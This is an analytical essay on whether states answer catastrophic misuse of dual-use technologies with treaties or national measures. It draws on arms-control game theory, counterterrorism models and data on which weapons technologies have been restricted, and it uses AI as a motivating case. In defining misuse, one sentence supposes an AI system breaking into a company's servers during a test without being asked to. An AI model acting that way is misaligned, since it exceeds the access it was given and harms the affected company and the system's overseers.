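# How States Respond to Catastrophic Misuse of Dual-Use Technology: Treaties or National Measures

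## Misuse events and the responses open to states

Many technologies have both civilian and military uses. An enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and much of the knowledge behind vaccines would also help someone spread a disease. When a state or a group uses such a technology to cause mass harm, other governments have to decide whether to restrict it, and with whom. Sometimes they have written treaties that their enemies also signed. At other times a few exporting countries have agreed on what not to sell, or each government has passed its own laws and built its own defences. Scholars disagree about which of these responses a catastrophe tends to produce. The spread of capable AI has revived the argument, because AI has many harmless uses but could also help people attack computer networks or develop pathogens.

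### What counts as misuse

EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an official summary of European export law, gives a standard definition of "dual-use" items as those, including software and technology, that have both civil and military purposes. The European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* (2021) also includes items that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Even this wider definition is a little narrow for the study of misuse, because a criminal gang's use of a technology is not military in the ordinary sense. Here, a dual-use technology means one with both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones.

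A misuse event is the deliberate use of a technology by a state, a group or a person to cause serious harm. This definition excludes accidents, such as the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. It also excludes weapons tests, which show what a weapon can do without using it on an enemy, and near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, which frighten governments without the harm occurring. Damage that an AI system does on its own is not misuse either, for instance if it breaks into a company's servers during a test whose designers didn't ask it to. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction between malicious use of AI and malfunction in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They add a third category of systemic risks, such as a simultaneous failure of the few AI providers on which banks and hospitals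 might come to depend.

The distinction between accidents and misuse matters because the politics differ. After an accident at a plant, neighbouring countries want better safety and early warning, the country that owns the plant usually does too, and no state has to give up a weapon. After a misuse event, there is a culprit, who may be a government, and the obvious remedy is to take away a capability that some states want to keep. Evidence from accidents therefore probably makes agreement look easier than it would be after an attack.

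Misuse also raises the problem of attribution, which means using evidence that other states accept to establish who or what caused an event. Investigators could trace the fallout from Chernobyl to a Soviet reactor, but governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19.

The bombing of Hiroshima counts as a misuse event here because it caused serious harm deliberately, whether or not that harm was justified. The word "misuse" is an awkward fit, since people who believe the atomic bomb shortened the war consider its use legitimate, while others consider it a crime. A committee of physicists had recommended against it in June 1945. Leaving Hiroshima out would also remove the largest case in which governments saw a new technology kill a city's people and then debated what to do. The case is unusual in that the state that had used the weapon also proposed placing it under international control.

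### A scale of responses

Governments' responses fall into five kinds, from the least commitment to the most.

| Response | What states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Condemn the event, hold an inquiry or sign a statement of principles | Bletchley Declaration on AI, 2023 |
| National measure | One state adopts a law, export control, sanction or defence programme alone | US export controls on technology that strategic competitors want |
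| Supplier group | A small set of states applies the same export controls, usually without a treaty | Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods |
| Treaty without verification | Many states accept a binding limit but agree on no formal way to check it | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Treaty with verification | Many states accept a binding limit and let inspectors or monitors check it | Chemical Weapons Convention |

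The last two rows are the usual forms of a multilateral restriction, which is a limit that many states, including rivals, accept. Verification refers to the ways the parties check on one another.

The responses are ordered by how far they bind states and how much they let other states see. The order doesn't rank effectiveness, since a well-enforced export law may do more good than a treaty that a signatory ignores. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements and concludes that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union was a party to the convention but ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Yet the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the convention because it was concerned about proprietary information. This reflects the transparency-security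 trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets and so weaken the inspected state.

A response can also weaken or end over time. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side to inspect the other's. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

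The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) fits none of the rows exactly, but it fits best beside the treaty without verification. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding duties, and ordered every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The resolution binds as many states as the broadest treaty, but each state carries it out through its own laws, as it would a national measure. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* describes the main check on compliance as an obligation to report progress to a committee.

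### Shared danger or self-protection

One expectation is that a shared danger makes agreement possible. Before a disaster, particular companies and armies are sure to lose from restraint, while the benefit is avoiding something that may never happen. A disaster changes that calculation. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how a crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens the people who could veto them and lets certain officials or experts act with unusual authority. When the harm crosses borders, acting alone is also not enough, because a national law can't stop a pathogen at the border and a restriction that rivals ignore leaves everyone exposed. Even enemies therefore stand to gain from a common rule, and after Chernobyl, states on both sides of the Cold War agreed on binding conventions within months.

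Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. People who write about AI often hope that a "warning shot" will open one. A warning shot is an event that falls short of the worst outcome but makes a larger future danger credible.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) formalise the shared-danger view in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They model two countries that each decide whether to speed up work on AI able to replace human thinking at most tasks. In their model, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risk of racing exceeds the advantage of finishing first. By that reasoning, an attack could make cooperation more stable by raising the risk that governments perceive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies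 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise holds that shared risks, including misuse, could create conditions for cooperation against the technology's spread.

Wilkinson and colleagues caution that not every crisis changes how states govern a technology, and that opportunities for change pass as attention moves on. Much depends on whether leaders present the event as a collective threat, whether others accept the authority of those in charge, whether suitable institutions exist and whether the main players' incentives align. In a related piece, Chatham House credits part of the success after Chernobyl to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed and gave governments a place to negotiate.

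A competing view is that fear makes each state look after itself first. A successful attack proves that the technology works as a weapon, which makes it more valuable to have. A government can strengthen its own defences at once, whereas a treaty requires it to trust an adversary it now has more reason to fear. The leading country has the most to lose from a limit, and the country behind suspects that the limit is meant to keep it there. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports both interest in cooperation and national self-interest in the years after 1945. Great powers briefly but seriously considered placing atomic energy under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, which by one account it saw as an attempt to cement US dominance.

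The late strategist Colin Gray took this argument to its extreme. According to LibraryCat's description of his book *House of Cards* (1992), his Arms Control Paradox holds that the more motivated nations are to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting arms. If so, states would reach agreements mainly when they need them least. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) extends the argument to a century of US negotiations, from the naval treaties of the 1920s to the halt in nuclear testing. Dodge argues that hostile governments use agreements to hold the United States back and break them when they become inconvenient, and that the talks have never had any power of their own to improve relations.

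In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses game theory to study a race in which a catastrophe would ruin winner and loser alike. A country suffers the disaster whether it or its rival causes it, so its decision about when to move depends only on the prize for winning, not on the size of the disaster. Warning shots don't slow such a race because they don't change the prize.

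The record poses problems for both sides. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that climate change counts against the shared-danger view, since scientists largely agree on the problem and joint action remains difficult. Climate change is a slow crisis, though, with no single day on which everyone saw the damage. Dodge writes for an institute that argues one side of this debate, and her main cases are negotiations over weapons that nobody had just used to shocking effect, so they bear on arms control in general more than on responses to misuse. The claim that adversaries ignore treaties also goes too far. Wasil and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow settled their disputes under START I, an earlier nuclear treaty, through diplomatic channels and the commission the treaty had set up. Tan's result depends on the assumption that whoever comes second gets almost nothing,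 which is plausible for very few technologies.

Much of the disagreement depends on who did the harm and how much the leading state would have to surrender. If terrorists attack, rival governments can each imagine being the next target, and a rule against terrorists doesn't require either to give up a weapon. Resolution 1540 fits this pattern because it concerns non-state actors, and the five permanent members of the Security Council, including rivals, were able to accept it after months of talks. If one of the rivals carried out the attack, or holds a large lead in the technology, the self-protection view looks much stronger.

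### Four tests

A new agreement alone is weak evidence on whether states respond to misuse with treaties or national measures. Whether rivals joined matters first, because both views allow for agreements among allies. Allies that jointly deny exports to an enemy, for example, are protecting themselves. Even a rival's membership may not mean it is cooperating. Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists on its own, which a member can do because the arrangement decides by consensus.

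Responses also differ in whether they bind states. More than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in 2023 but took on no enforceable duty. A single document can contain both binding and non-binding provisions. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reads the first three paragraphs of Resolution 1540 as legally binding, because they declare what "all states shall" do, and the rest as carrying only political weight.

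Response time is easy to measure but can mislead. National measures nearly always come first, since one government can act in weeks and a treaty needs many governments to agree. Early national action is therefore weak evidence for the self-protection view. Later events are better evidence, because they show whether a wider agreement follows or governments stop once their own rules make them feel safe enough.

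The last test is whether the response was already under way, and people who credit crises with policy change skip it more often than the others. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues warning shots, lists the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as having reinforced safety regulation that was already tightening. The US regulator dated from 1975, and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. The accident may therefore have added little. An event could matter more when a finished text lacks only political support, because it could lead governments to adopt the text instead of leaving it unused for another decade. Chatham House gives the example of a US-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, which was fully drafted years before governments reached political agreement on it in 2016.

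### What a few cases can show

Catastrophic misuse is rare, and the few cases differ in the weapon, the culprit, the number of dead and the relations among the great powers at the time. With so few cases and so many differences, no statistical method can isolate the effect of any one factor.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. Suppose twenty disasters occur and four lead to treaties. A researcher who starts from the four treaties will find a disaster behind each one and may conclude that disasters produce treaties, though only one in five did. Similar selection problems recur in the literature. Wasil and colleagues study existing arrangements, which can show how such arrangements work but not how often shocks produce them. Wilkinson and colleagues say they chose their three main cases (the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19) partly for the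 diversity of the responses. Only WannaCry is clearly a misuse event. Dodge has the opposite problem because that study looked specifically for failures.

Long delays between an event and a response also make it hard to tell whether one caused the other. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb and the superpowers had come close to war over Cuba. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the two sides could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapon from spreading. No one knows how much the memory of 1945 contributed.

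The old cases are still useful. Hatz argues that comparing nuclear weapons with AI can give people a vocabulary for strategic problems, warn them off approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals thinkable, and none of these uses requires the technologies to be closely alike. The cases can show how a response came about and what blocked it, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how likely the next attack is to end in a treaty. The delays also make recent events hard to interpret, because a year or two after an attack there would probably be no treaty whether agreement was impossible or merely slow.

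## Models of when states choose a treaty over acting alone

Past cases are too few to settle what makes a government prefer an agreement to its own measures. Game theorists instead model what each government wants and what it can observe, then work out when it would do better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. The answer depends a lot on whether the danger comes from a rival state or from terrorists.

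### A bargain between two rivals

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle keep the money by agreeing to whatever settlement they would reach after arming. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, explains little, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by allowing inspections. They instead ask why states so often refuse inspections.

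In the model, two states, A and B, are in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory. B could also build a new weapon, which A wants to prevent. In each round A either makes B an offer or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept, and whether to spend money on the weapon. If the work fails, B can try again in the next round. If it succeeds, A finds out at once and has to make better offers from then on, because B would now do better in a war.

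Coe and Vaynman consider only cases in which the weapon is worth its cost to B, so without an agreement B builds it. A then fights, joins the arms race or accepts B's weapon, and each of these responses wastes something. An agreement avoids this waste and lets the two states share what they save. B doesn't build the weapon, and in return A makes more generous offers than it otherwise would. If A catches B cheating, A stops making these offers and both states go back to acting without an agreement.

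Suppose that A has no inspectors on B's territory and relies on spies and satellites. A deal then holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much both states value the next round relative to this one, between 0 and 1 |
| λ | The chance that one round of secret work gives B the weapon |
| τ | The chance that A spots the work in a given round |
| S | The surplus, or what a deal saves the two states together compared with having none |
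| k | What a round of secret work costs B |
| W | What B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon |
| V | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon |

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one round: the probability of getting the weapon times its value, minus the cost of the work. The left side is B's expected loss. A can give B at most the whole surplus in return for complying. B loses that surplus if the work succeeds, because A can observe the finished weapon, and also if the work fails and A detects it.

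Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and W − V = 8, the right side is 0.66. If A has a 10 percent chance per round of spotting the work (τ = 0.1) and a deal would save the two states 2 between them (S = 2), the left side is 0.36. B would cheat, and A knows it, so there is no deal. If a terrible event then makes A value avoiding a race much more, so that S rises to 4, the left side becomes 0.72 and the deal holds. But if the weapon is easier to hide, so that τ is only 0.02, the left side is 0.45 even with S = 4, and the deal fails again.

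So a shock can raise the value of a deal and lower the chance of detection it requires, even if cheating is no easier to detect. With these numbers, A needs a 27 percent chance per round of spotting the work before the shock and only about 8 percent after it. That drop may be enough for a weapon that spies can see reasonably well, but probably not for one that fits in an ordinary laboratory.

The event could also change the right side. Suppose B learns from the attack how well the weapon works, and W − V rises from 8 to 9. The right side is now 0.76, slightly more than 0.72, so the shock no longer makes a deal possible. The algebra alone does not determine whether shared danger brings rivals together, which is in effect a claim about S, or fear makes each state look after itself, which is largely a claim about W − V.

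At some point, greater fear of conflict also stops making a deal more likely. Under the condition given in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, A tolerates B's programme if conflict looks bad enough. B then has much less to fear from getting caught, and a deal would save only the money that B spends on arming.

### Why a state may refuse inspectors

When A can't see enough from outside, B can let monitors in. If the monitors learned only whether B was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. That level could be far from perfect. In the invented example, raising A's chance of spotting the work from 2 to 30 percent would lift the left side from 0.45 to 1.41, about twice what the deal needs.

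The trouble is the transparency-security trade-off. A team that checks a base for banned missiles may also find out how many legal missiles it holds and how one might attack it, so B has to worry about A breaking the deal as well. A deal with inspections must still satisfy the inequality above, with the higher τ and with S and V recalculated for the harm that A could do to a state whose secrets it knows. It must also satisfy this one:

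1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_A is what A can expect from a war or a race once it has seen inside B. V₀ is what B can expect if it shuts the inspectors out and returns to having no deal. The right side is the total value the two states have to divide, now and in all later rounds, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left side is the sum of what A could get by exploiting its access and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The 1 stands for the current round, which the two have already divided. If the left side is larger than the right, no division will keep both states in the deal.

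More inspection raises τ, which makes B easier to deter, but it also raises W_A, which makes A harder to restrain. Sometimes a range of inspection levels is thorough enough to deter B and limited enough to restrain A. When secrets leak quickly, no level may do both.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. A plant that makes uranium or plutonium for bombs is large, slow and hard to disguise, and a country has few of them. Turning the material into a weapon is smaller, quicker work that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to search places where a country keeps its other secrets. Inspectors also have to look more closely when a technology resembles its civilian version, so Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power.

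Inspectors are also a bigger risk to a government that hides the state of its army and economy than to one whose newspapers report on both. When the model lets both states arm and inspect each other, the surplus has to outweigh both temptations at once, and a severe enough trade-off on either side prevents a deal.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of arms competition. Iraq is the clearest example of inspections failing because of what else they would reveal. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside, so it demanded access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Hussein lived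 in the palaces and relied on the office to protect his life. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites. American officials took this as proof that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The case supports the trade-off but fits the model imperfectly. In the model, both states know each other's payoffs, but by Coe and Vaynman's own account, Washington was largely unaware of how much Saddam feared the inspections. A better understanding of his fears might not have produced a deal, though it would have weakened one argument for the war.

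Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but reached no agreement on land or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties used no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought that checking the number of ships by inspection was "clearly unnecessary". Land and air forces were harder to monitor, because factories that built airliners could switch to bombers and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Inspection could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany, but Britain feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low. France, which relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, would then have had reason to doubt the promise.

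These governments had just come through a war that killed millions, so S was presumably high, yet they restricted only what they could already see. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for the rival explanation that governments were trying to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Historians report that each government described the weapons it relied on most as defensive. A ban on all motor vehicles would have meant that inspectors didn't have to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but Coe and Vaynman point out that it might have cost the civilian economy too much. The same problem comes up with any dual-use technology that people depend on.

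The Cold War cases show how changes in monitoring affected negotiations. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces but failed to agree. Similar negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, later succeeded after satellites had made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos. The intermediate-range missiles of the 1980s were smaller and moved on trucks, so satellites were not enough to count them. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar.

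In the second round, American negotiators proposed inspecting a single production plant. Their sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union accepted inspections, and the two sides agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. This is probably the most encouraging case for anyone who wants verified limits, because better procedures and instruments helped make a deal possible. The Soviet leadership had also changed between the rounds, however, so the sensor doesn't fully explain the agreement.

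The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the theory covers more than a few minor cases. But Coe and Vaynman judged the severity of each trade-off mostly from officials' statements and writings, and officials who have decided against a treaty will naturally mention the risk of spying, whether or not it was their main reason. Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensing, more open societies and trusted outside inspectors should all make deals easier. However, Iraq shows how fragile outside inspection can be, and a government can't create any of these conditions in the weeks after an attack.

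### Leading powers against everyone else

Rivals sometimes share an interest in keeping a weapon from third parties, which makes agreement much easier. Coe and Vaynman studied this case in an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), which H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) covered alongside other work on the spread of nuclear weapons. People usually explain the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most countries give up the bomb in return for benefits, or as a cartel, in which the countries that have the bomb stop others from getting it.

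Coe and Vaynman argue that the two accounts have to be combined. Some countries want the bomb so badly that no reasonable benefit would persuade them to forgo it, so the superpowers have to coerce them. The superpowers have to do this together, because a country under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other for protection. But coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most countries comply voluntarily. The United States and the Soviet Union were willing to work together because they had seen early on how the spread of the bomb harmed their own alliances.

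The result is a multilateral restriction that nearly every state can sign, but it depends on two rivals who gave up very little. To keep the bomb from others, neither had to surrender its own weapons or let the other inspect its bases, so the transparency-security trade-off barely arose between them. A broad agreement should therefore be easier to reach when the leading powers already have the technology.

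The arrangement depends on the leading powers' willingness to maintain it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation behind the nuclear regime. The institute, which advocates military restraint, thinks all three still have a strategic interest in reviving that cooperation. However, cooperation among three powers can break down in more ways than cooperation between two.

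### Guarding the house or going after the burglar

The models suggest that governments have trouble cooperating against terrorists, even though they face a common enemy. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from proactive ones, which target a terrorist group's members, camps and supporters.

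Defensive measures tend to move the danger elsewhere. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira 2008) recounts that after American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell sharply while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. The same can happen between countries, when one government's security measures make another's cities the easier target. Proactive measures, such as destroying a terrorist group, make every other target safer, but the government that takes them pays for them alone.

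*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003) assigns payoffs to two policies. A country that guards its own territory gains 6, but both countries lose 4 from its action. A country that acts against the source loses 6, and both countries gain 4. In *Counterterrorism* (Arce and Sandler 2005), governments can use either policy or both. Combining Sandler's numbers gives a simplified version of that choice, with country A's result first in each pair.

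| | B acts against the source | B guards its own territory |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts against the source** | 2, 2 | −6, 6 |
| **A guards its own territory** | 6, −6 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by guarding its own territory (6 rather than 2, or −2 rather than −6), and the same is true for B. Both therefore guard, and both end up worse off than if they had acted together against the source. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries can also choose to do nothing, each still chooses to guard, and their combined payoff is lower than under any other combination of choices. Arce and Sandler conclude that governments usually take too little action against the source and often spend too much effort on guarding their own territory.

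In this game, a binding agreement to act together would be worth 4 to each country, but each could gain another 4 by breaking it. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in such games, because a country that cheats today can expect others to cheat tomorrow. Sandler doubts that this helps governments much, since they look only as far as the next election. He argues that terrorist groups plan further ahead and have been better at cooperating with one another.

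The result changes if the terrorists concentrate on one country. If A's own benefit from acting against the source rose above 8 and the other numbers stayed the same, A would switch to acting, whatever B did. B could then stay at home and benefit from the added safety. This fits the American-led campaign in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although other countries joined it as allies.

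Governments can also spend too little on defence. When terrorists mostly attack foreigners, the host government has little reason to spend money on stopping them. Sandler gives the example of the Greek group 17 November, which carried out 146 attacks between 1973 and 2002, when police made their first arrests after one of the group's bombs went off by accident. Partial cooperation can also make things worse. If governments share intelligence about which country the terrorists prefer to attack but don't coordinate their defences, each may use the information to push the attack onto another country.

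The September 11 attacks are a useful test of these models because the attackers misused a civilian technology and had few defenders among governments. Writing in 2003, Sandler thought that the worldwide effort against terrorism had changed only marginally. Governments shared some intelligence but still refused extraditions, and the freezing of terrorist funds had slowed after early progress. He expected only partial cooperation unless terrorists used weapons of mass destruction. His verdict was a little early, since the Security Council passed Resolution 1540 the following year. But the resolution leaves implementation to national laws, which is roughly what the game predicts.

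### The weakest link

Some protections are only as effective as the worst-prepared participant's contribution. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term "weakest link" for this kind of good. A sea wall, for instance, protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation, has applied the idea to eradicating diseases, where a single country with continuing infections can undo every other country's work.

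Terrorists look for the weakest defenses. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in luggage transferred from a Malta flight, and airlines did not screen such bags again. Careful screening by one airline therefore did not protect against carelessness at another. As Sandler and Siqueira note, this also gives each airline less reason to be careful. Sandler (2005), in *Collective versus unilateral responses to terrorism*, argues that cooperation is especially hard when outsiders can undo what the participants have done. For example, if most countries freeze a terrorist group's accounts, the group can move its money to a country that doesn't.

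This is the best argument for wide membership when the danger comes from terrorists. The obstacle is different from the one between rival states. A poor country with badly guarded laboratories usually isn't cheating, so an agreement that relies only on the threat of punishment will achieve little there. The country may need money and trained staff, which richer countries have a selfish reason to provide. Countries that profit from being lax, such as a haven for secret bank accounts, are a harder problem.

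The argument has limits because not every weak point matters. Several of the models that Sandler and Siqueira review imply that a government with a fixed budget should leave some low-value targets unguarded. That makes sense when an attack on such a target would do little damage, but not for a contagious disease, which can spread far from where it got out.

### What the models leave out

The most serious omission is domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker with one set of interests. They defend this by arguing that politicians fight over arms control mainly because the trade-off is severe. In their account, hawks object to a treaty because the monitoring that would satisfy them is too intrusive for the other side to accept. The history of the intermediate-range missiles suggests that this is only partly right. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their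 generals had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would do little harm to the military balance. If they were right, domestic politics helped create the trade-off that had blocked the first round of talks.

Models of terrorism have begun to include voters, and they mostly suggest that voters make cooperation harder. In Siqueira and Sandler's model, voters in two democracies facing a common threat have a reason to elect a leader who worries less about terrorism than they do, because the other country will then have to do more of the fighting and draw more of the retaliation. When voters in both countries do this, total effort falls. Sandler and Siqueira also describe a model by Bueno de Mesquita in which voters reward only the measures they can see, so governments spend too much on visible security and neglect quieter work. After a catastrophe,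 that would favour guards and new national laws over years of technical talks on verification. The effect can be reversed where countries already overspend on defence to push attacks onto each other, because voters may then choose leaders who spend less.

Attribution is also missing from Coe and Vaynman's model, in which A sometimes fails to notice cheating but never wrongly accuses B. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain but leave the results broadly the same. After a real attack, false alarms may be more common than that, particularly if investigators can't tell a state programme from a criminal group or an accident.

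The models also barely address how long fear lasts, which matters because S is the value of a deal over all future rounds. If A's fear fades after a year or two, B has little reason to expect A's generosity to outlast it, and the surplus that can hold B to a deal may be much smaller than one would guess from the public mood in the first weeks.

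## Which technologies have been restricted: evidence from data sets

The models suggest that rivals can limit a weapon when they can detect cheating without learning too much else about each other, but they don't show how often real governments meet that condition. Two data sets provide some evidence. One sorts weapons technologies by how hard they are to inspect, and the other records when adversaries sign agreements.

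### Twenty-four weapons technologies

Almost every technology has a civilian use, including those that treaties limit, so dual use alone can't explain why some limits fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two attributes matter. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration determines how much inspectors could learn about things the treaty doesn't cover, and so how severe the trade-off between transparency and security is.

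Scholars had no accepted list of weapons technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe made one. They drew on earlier studies, the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and histories of failed negotiations. The list covers everything that modern states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform. It leaves out support functions, manufacturing methods and components such as microprocessors.

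They then graded each technology high or low on distinguishability and integration. For distinguishability, they looked at physical features, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. For integration, they looked at the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies produce 29 cases.

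| Combination | Cases | Example | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits on numbers, at first without inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections of civilian plants |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
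| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Satellites and other space technology since 1970 | Nothing new, despite repeated talks |

The best evidence comes from parallel negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. In June 1979 they signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons stalled because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but couldn't work out how to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The talks failed again in the late 1980s, just as both countries were accepting intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles. Bad relations can't explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, although they may also have valued anti-satellite weapons more.

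The missile case is harder to interpret. When the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different from them. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the later agreements to this change, whereas Coe and Vaynman attributed them to better satellites. Both probably mattered, since silos help to identify missiles only if satellites can photograph them.

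Nuclear technology shows why inspections are sometimes acceptable. An enrichment plant can serve civilian or military purposes, so states needed inspectors inside. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from the rest of a country's forces and industry, which limits what else inspectors can learn. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no security concern beyond the civilian nuclear programme. Even in this group, only three of the six cases produced agreements.

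States kept inspectors at a distance or did without them when a technology was widely used and outsiders could recognise it. In eight instances they relied entirely on their own intelligence gathering. After the Korean War, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

### Where biological and cyber weapons fall

Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control has a "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They include cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Biotechnology fits because lethal biological agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses, and many civilian industries use the technology.

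The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find in this group. They count it as support for their theory because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. This reading is a bit generous, because if both a missing treaty and a signed treaty without verification support the theory, very little could count against it. A more cautious conclusion is that these attributes help to predict whether states can check a limit, but are less reliable for predicting whether states will sign one. A misuse event could therefore still lead to a treaty on a technology in the dead zone, though the treaty would probably be unenforceable.

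Vaynman and Volpe's classification of biotechnology is also open to question. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as weapons for specialised units, and say that related civilian technology is widespread. Yet they class chemical technology with nuclear technology, as having few military uses, and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. If they had classed biotechnology with chemical technology, the data would suggest that inspections for biological weapons are difficult but possible, as they were for chemical weapons.

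For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating what states do rather than what they own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did roughly this by restricting the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than work in a laboratory. A rule against use suits cases of misuse well because the misuse is itself the violation. However, other states can respond only after the damage is done, and they first have to agree on who did it.

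### Political upheaval and two paths to agreement

The attributes of a technology change slowly, so they can't explain why rivals sign in one year and not in another. Vaynman (2026) examines this timing in her book *Enemies in Agreement*. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her definition is broad and includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

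Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely after domestic political volatility, meaning changes in a country's politics that could shift its foreign policy, such as new leaders, cabinet changes or public unrest. She thinks uncertainty can help states reach agreements, though political scientists usually associate it with conflict. A government that feels sure about its rival has little reason to sign an agreement, because it can cooperate informally with a rival it trusts and won't bother negotiating with one it expects to cheat.

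The kind of agreement that follows depends on how much the states trusted each other before. States that used to trust each other hedge by putting their informal understandings in writing and adding light monitoring, such as exchanges of information. States that expected cheating may risk cooperating, but only with intensive monitoring.

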